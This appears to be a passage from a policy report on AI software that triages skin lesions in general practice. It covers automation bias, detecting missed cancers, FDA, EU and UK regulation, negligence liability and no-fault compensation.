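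Labelling a mole "Benign" may weaken the advice to keep watching it, because the word sounds final and the patient hears that a computer has cleared the mole. DermaSensor's "Monitor" label at least implies that someone should look again. A GP could tell the patient that the software sometimes misses cancers, describe the changes that matter and keep the photograph for comparison.

A booked follow-up is more dependable than asking patients to decide when to return, but it uses GP appointments. Following up every patient the GPs in the cohort do not refer would mean seeing about 5,700 people again. Seeing only the 1,460 whose referral was dropped after a "benign" label would still take more than two GP appointments for every unnecessary referral avoided.

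### Finding the cancers that nobody referred

A practice can see within weeks that its referrals have fallen, but it may not learn for years that it has missed more cancers, because patients who are not referred rarely get a biopsy or a specialist's opinion. Some patients with missed cancers return when the lesion has grown, some go to another practice, and some die of something else without anyone knowing they had cancer.

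This gap makes the software look better than it is. Hospitals record diagnoses only for the patients who reach them. If GPs followed every label, they would refer no cancers that the software had labelled benign, and the hospital's records of their referrals would show a sensitivity of 100%, however many cancers the software had missed. The four mislabelled cancers in the study by Earnshaw and colleagues were found because a dermatologist reviewed every planned discharge, a check that GP surgeries don't have.

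One remedy is to link GP records to laboratory results and cancer registrations for every patient who was not referred. The practice would need to have recorded the lesion's location, the software's label and the GP's first plan. This follow-up is cheap and covers every patient, but it is slow. If doctors find only 10% of missed cancers a year, a check after 12 months would probably reveal one of the nine. By then the software may have changed, as DERM did nine months into the study by Thomas and colleagues. Earnshaw and colleagues add that the algorithm can be adjusted to how much risk each hospital trust will accept, so results from one setting may not apply to another.

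Random review gives an answer sooner. A dermatologist examines a sample of the patients who stayed at home, in person or from good photographs, without seeing the software's label. The sample should include a larger share of the patients whose plan the GP changed, because false reassurance does its harm in that group. In the cohort, reviewing half of those 1,460 patients and 5% of the other 4,200 or so would mean about 940 reviews. When estimating the total number of cancers, each one found in the first group would count as two, and each one found in the second as 20.

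Such a sample would contain only four or five of the nine extra missed cancers, so practices would have to pool their results. They would also need to review more patients with darker skin, because the sample would otherwise include too few cancers in this group to show whether the software works for them. At 5 minutes a photograph, 940 reviews would take 78 hours, almost half of the specialist time that the 658 avoided referrals had saved. A service could review fewer patients once the early results were good, and return to the full rate whenever the manufacturer changed the software. The reviews would also benefit some patients directly, because the practice could recall anyone with a suspicious lesion within weeks.

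## Who may use these systems and who is responsible

A GP practice can choose its own safeguards, but regulators decide which software a company may sell and for which users. In the United States, software that only advises a health professional can be exempt from regulation as a medical device, on the assumption that the professional will check the advice. The professional usually remains responsible for the decision, even when checking the advice takes skills they lack.

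### The American exemption

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that software must meet to be excluded. The table shows how they apply to three kinds of software.

| Condition | Labels a mole from a photograph | Advises a doctor on referral for chronic back pain | Advises a patient from typed symptoms |
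|---|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images or signals from the body | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| Uses ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and single test results | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| Supports a health professional's decision without directing it | Fails | Fails, but the FDA may not enforce the rules | Fails |
| Lets the professional independently review the basis of the advice | Makes no difference | Depends on the design | Fails |

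The FDA counts any picture, even an everyday snapshot, as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose. Skin software that works from photographs is therefore always a medical device, however well it explains its answers.

Independent review is often the deciding condition for software that works from symptoms or patient records. The FDA recommends that developers tell users what information the software needs, how they built and tested it, and which of the patient's data were missing or unexpected. In one FDA example, software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram fails this condition because the doctor cannot see which parts of the patient's record it used or which of them influenced the suggestions.

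This condition concerns what the software is designed to allow. Developers may sometimes need to test usability, but the FDA does not ask them to show that users reject wrong advice more often than right advice. Its definition of a health professional is based on licensing, so it includes practical nurses, dentists and clinical social workers. In its examples of acceptable software, the FDA assumes that the user has enough time and training to assess the evidence, which may not be true of a non-expert.

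### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance drew complaints that it imposed conditions Congress had not written into the law, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and a corrected one on 29 January.

Under the 2022 guidance, the FDA considered automation bias and time pressure when deciding whether software supported a decision or directed it. The FDA has since removed both factors from that test. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* interprets this change as a way for more software to avoid regulation. But FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirmed in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency still considers both factors when judging whether a professional can independently review the advice.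 An alarm for sepsis or stroke is still a medical device, because the doctor has little time to question it.

The change is more significant for software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA used to regulate it as a device because one specific answer directs the doctor. Such software still formally fails the condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three conditions. One of the FDA's examples sorts patients with chronic low back pain into conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon. A tool that advises non-specialists on referral can therefore reach them without FDA review. A cancer risk score such as QCancer would probably qualify too, since another example is a score that predicts future heart problems.

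The National Law Review points out that the guidance does not specify how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate. This is a serious gap, because a doctor who consults the back-pain tool is trying to find out which option is appropriate. If the tool wrongly recommends conservative treatment, the doctor sees only one answer, just as when the tool is right. A list of both options would at least remind the doctor to consider the other.

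The FDA did not extend the exemption to software for patients because the law limits it to software for health professionals. Software that gives patients medical recommendations is a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. The law therefore gives the most protection to patients, who are least able to check the advice, but how much protection they get in practice depends on enforcement.

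In August 2026 the FDA asked for views on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It suggested judging risk by how far a system acts on its own and how much harm a wrong output could do. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA acknowledged some users may be unable to recognise wrong output, and asked whether telling patients to talk to their doctor makes advice any less directive. The FDA also asked how to weigh too much care against too little in triage, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's paper creates no duties for manufacturers, but it drew hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

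### DermaSensor's intended user

DermaSensor was the first AI device for detecting skin cancer that the FDA authorised for non-specialists. Venkatesh and colleagues note that two earlier devices, MelaFind and Nevisense, were only for dermatologists. DermaSensor provides a second opinion for "physicians who are not dermatologists", and the FDA wrote the user's lack of specialist training into the regulation. In March 2026, the FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* moved the dermatologists' devices into the same risk class as DermaSensor but kept them in a separate category for physicians trained in skin cancer.

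The word "physicians" also excludes nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who see many American primary care patients. Jabbour and colleagues found that wrong AI scores reduced this group's accuracy more than physicians', which is some reason for caution.

According to the FDA's decision summary, in the copy hosted by Innolitics, so many false alarms are acceptable because a missed cancer is more dangerous and because doctors can use their own judgement to offset some of the false alarms. The FDA also estimated that, to match the device's sensitivity without its help, doctors would have to refer so readily that they cleared only 9% of harmless lesions, compared with 20.7% for the device.

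In one of the FDA's supporting studies, 77 primary care doctors decided whether to refer each lesion, first without the device's result and then with it. The FDA reports that the doctors correctly changed 248 decisions to "refer" and wrongly changed 49 to "do not refer", and it takes this five-to-one ratio as evidence of an overall benefit. But the ratio counts only cancers, so it omits unnecessary referrals of harmless lesions. With the device, the share of cancers the doctors referred rose from 80.5% to 86.3%, while the share of harmless lesions they correctly chose not to refer fell from 45.7% to 35.1%.

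If 14% of lesions are cancers, as in the device's main study, these changes mean about 11 extra referrals of harmless lesions for each additional cancer referred. That is well within the 32 that NICE's 3% threshold implies. If only 3% are cancers, the number rises to about 59. Using the device on every mole could therefore easily do more harm than good, so the FDA's case for it depends on doctors following the label and using it only on lesions they already find suspicious.

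The device was also weakest on the most dangerous cancer, flagging 24 of 29 melanomas (83%) in the main study. The FDA had few melanomas on darker skin to judge the device by, so under the label, doctors should refer patients with darker skin who have suspicious pigmented lesions mainly on the basis of their own clinical concern. This is cautious, but it leaves doctors relying on the judgement the device was meant to improve. In the main study, doctors alone caught 8 of 12 melanomas on darker skin, and the device caught 10. Venkatesh and colleagues report that the FDA requires further testing in under-represented groups now that the device is on sale.

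### European and British rules

The EU's AI Act is more explicit about over-reliance. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output and override it. The design must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations for people to act on. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It does not specify whether a GP who understands the software but cannot read a skin lesion is competent enough.

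Awareness alone is weak protection, since wrong suggestions misled even the physicians with AI training in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act normally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it does not require a second person to confirm a diagnosis.

Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act because EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law passed this year moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to uses that the Act lists separately, including the triage of emergency patients, and the second to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. EU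 device law already requires manufacturers to consider their users' knowledge, experience and training when they design devices to prevent errors.

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) usually treats decision-support software as a medical device if it applies its own reasoning to a patient's data, even when a clinician makes the decision. In its guidance *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software as a medical device* (2023), the MHRA asks manufacturers to specify the intended users, patients and setting. A company that has tested its software only with dermatologists would therefore need a good reason to claim the results apply to GPs. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. The commission has asked for evidence on how regulators, companies, healthcare organisations and individuals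 should share responsibility.

### What a GP risks

Suppose the man in the opening consultation has a melanoma, and the GP sends him home because the software labelled the mole "benign". To win damages in England, he would have to show that the GP was negligent. Courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have supported the decision and whether that view stands up to logical scrutiny. They would compare the GP with other GPs, not with dermatologists. Even so, this GP would have a weak defence because the mole met NICE's criteria for urgent referral. The defence would be stronger if the mole had not met them.

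The patient would also have to prove that the delay probably made the outcome worse. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a GP wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless, which delayed his cancer treatment by about nine months. The delay cut his estimated chance of surviving ten years without the disease from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords still rejected his claim, because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. Some patients harmed by a false "benign" label would presumably lose for the same reason.

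Since 2019, a state-backed scheme has covered negligence claims against NHS GPs in England, so they rarely pay damages themselves. But a claim can take years, and a complaint can lead to an investigation by the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors. The table shows when the GP is most exposed.

| Software's advice | GP follows it | GP rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "benign" label | No referral, no harm | Unnecessary referral, little legal risk |
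| False "benign" label | Missed cancer, possible claim | Cancer referred |
| Correct warning | Cancer referred | Missed cancer despite a recorded warning |
| False warning | Unnecessary referral, little legal risk | No referral, no harm |

Only two of the eight outcomes carry a serious legal risk, and the GP can avoid both by referring the patient. Fear of being sued therefore probably increases referrals, as it did for some of the GPs Burns and colleagues interviewed. This fear gives a GP a strong reason to follow a warning, even if it looks wrong, and little reason to accept a correct "benign" label. Other patients may wait longer because of the referral, but they are unlikely to sue the GP who made it.

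Professional guidance could reverse this pressure. If NICE advised GPs that they could rely on a "benign" label for certain lesions, following the label would become accepted practice and easier for a GP to defend. GPs who now refer patients to protect themselves might then refer fewer harmless lesions. But the same guidance would help to protect a GP who followed a wrong "benign" label after barely looking at the lesion.

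### Whether over-reliance is negligent

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) argues that over-reliance on advisory AI often isn't negligent. In its example, a junior doctor in a busy emergency department sees a patient with chest pain. Her department has told her to use an AI system that she believes is more accurate than the average heart specialist. The system gives a 76% chance of condition A, 13% of condition B and 11% for eight other conditions combined. She treats the patient for A, but the patient has one of the eight, for which that treatment is dangerous.

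Holm and colleagues discuss a non-specialist doctor who followed an AI system's wrong advice. They note that she may be legally negligent if an emergency specialist would have made the right decision. But she was short of time and had been told to trust the system, and overruling it may have felt like overruling a senior colleague on the phone. They think it would be perverse to call most doctors in this position negligent, though a doctor who accepts obviously flawed advice still could be.

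Their argument about working conditions is persuasive, but the example is less clear than they suggest. The system had shown a 24% chance that the patient did not have condition A, so the doctor had a reason to ask how dangerous the treatment would be in that case. The system may not have made an error. If it is well calibrated and gives 100 such patients a 76% probability of condition A, about 24 of them will have something else.

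Patients who try to hold the manufacturer responsible also face a problem, because one missed melanoma does not show that the software is defective. Software that catches 95% of cancers will miss one in 20 even when it works as described. Holm and colleagues add that a patient may struggle to decide whether to sue the doctor's employer, the hospital for an unsafe system of care, or the developer. Even the developer may be unable to explain in ordinary language why the software produced a particular answer.

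The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, should make some of these claims easier. It counts software as a product and does not require the patient to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one. The manufacturer can still argue that the software performed as well as anyone was entitled to expect.

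### Compensation without fault

Holm and colleagues think these difficulties strengthen the case for no-fault compensation, which pays injured patients without requiring them to show that anyone was to blame. New Zealand has had such a scheme since 1974. Patients there cannot sue for damages, but they can claim for a treatment injury that was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of their treatment. General taxation and a levy on workers pay for the scheme. Between 1992 and 2005, patients had to show a medical error. Removing that requirement improved access to compensation but increased the cost.

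No-fault compensation might also reduce defensive referrals, since a GP would have less reason to fear a lawsuit after accepting a reasonable "benign" label. Doctors might report the software's mistakes more readily if doing so did not expose them to a claim.

The main objection is cost. If a fund paid an average of £50,000 for each missed cancer, the nine extra missed cancers in the earlier cohort of 10,000 lesions would cost £450,000. That is £45 per lesion, more than the £30 that DERM costs per referral. The fund could not distinguish these nine patients from the 30 whose cancers GPs would have missed anyway, and paying all 39 would cost £195 per lesion. The actual cost could be far lower, because doctors would find some of the cancers before the delay did lasting harm.

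A fund would also have to decide which missed cancers qualify for compensation. If everyone knows that software misses 5% of cancers, an insurer could call a miss an ordinary consequence of using it. Critics of no-fault schemes argue that people take less care when nobody is blamed. Charging manufacturers according to how many cancers their software missed would preserve some incentive to be careful, but someone would first have to find those cancers among the patients who stayed at home.

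### When the person deciding cannot check

Holm and colleagues point to a stricter idea of human involvement in European data protection law, which generally gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. Under official guidance, a human reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. A GP has the authority to reject a "benign" label but may not have the competence to know when to reject it. A GP who accepts every label has in effect made the software autonomous, without the monitoring that NICE requires of hospitals using DERM.

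Most GPs are probably somewhere between these extremes. In the experiment by Micocci and colleagues, more than half of the GPs who had the right plan for the melanoma kept it. GPs can also check things that require no skill in reading lesions, such as whether the mole has changed, whether it meets NICE's criteria and whether the software is suitable for that part of the body. It is reasonable to hold them responsible for those checks, but much less reasonable to blame them for not noticing that the software misread a photograph, when a company sold them the software because they find such photographs hard to read.

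Before approving a system, regulators could test the assumption that a human makes the decision. They could require the manufacturer to test its intended users on realistic cases, including some that the software got wrong, and to report the users' rates of over-reliance and under-reliance. If GPs rejected false "benign" labels hardly more often than correct ones, the manufacturer could not credibly present their judgement as a safeguard. The regulator could then ask for the same evidence as for an autonomous system, and the manufacturer would have a weaker case for holding the GP responsible for the software's mistakes.
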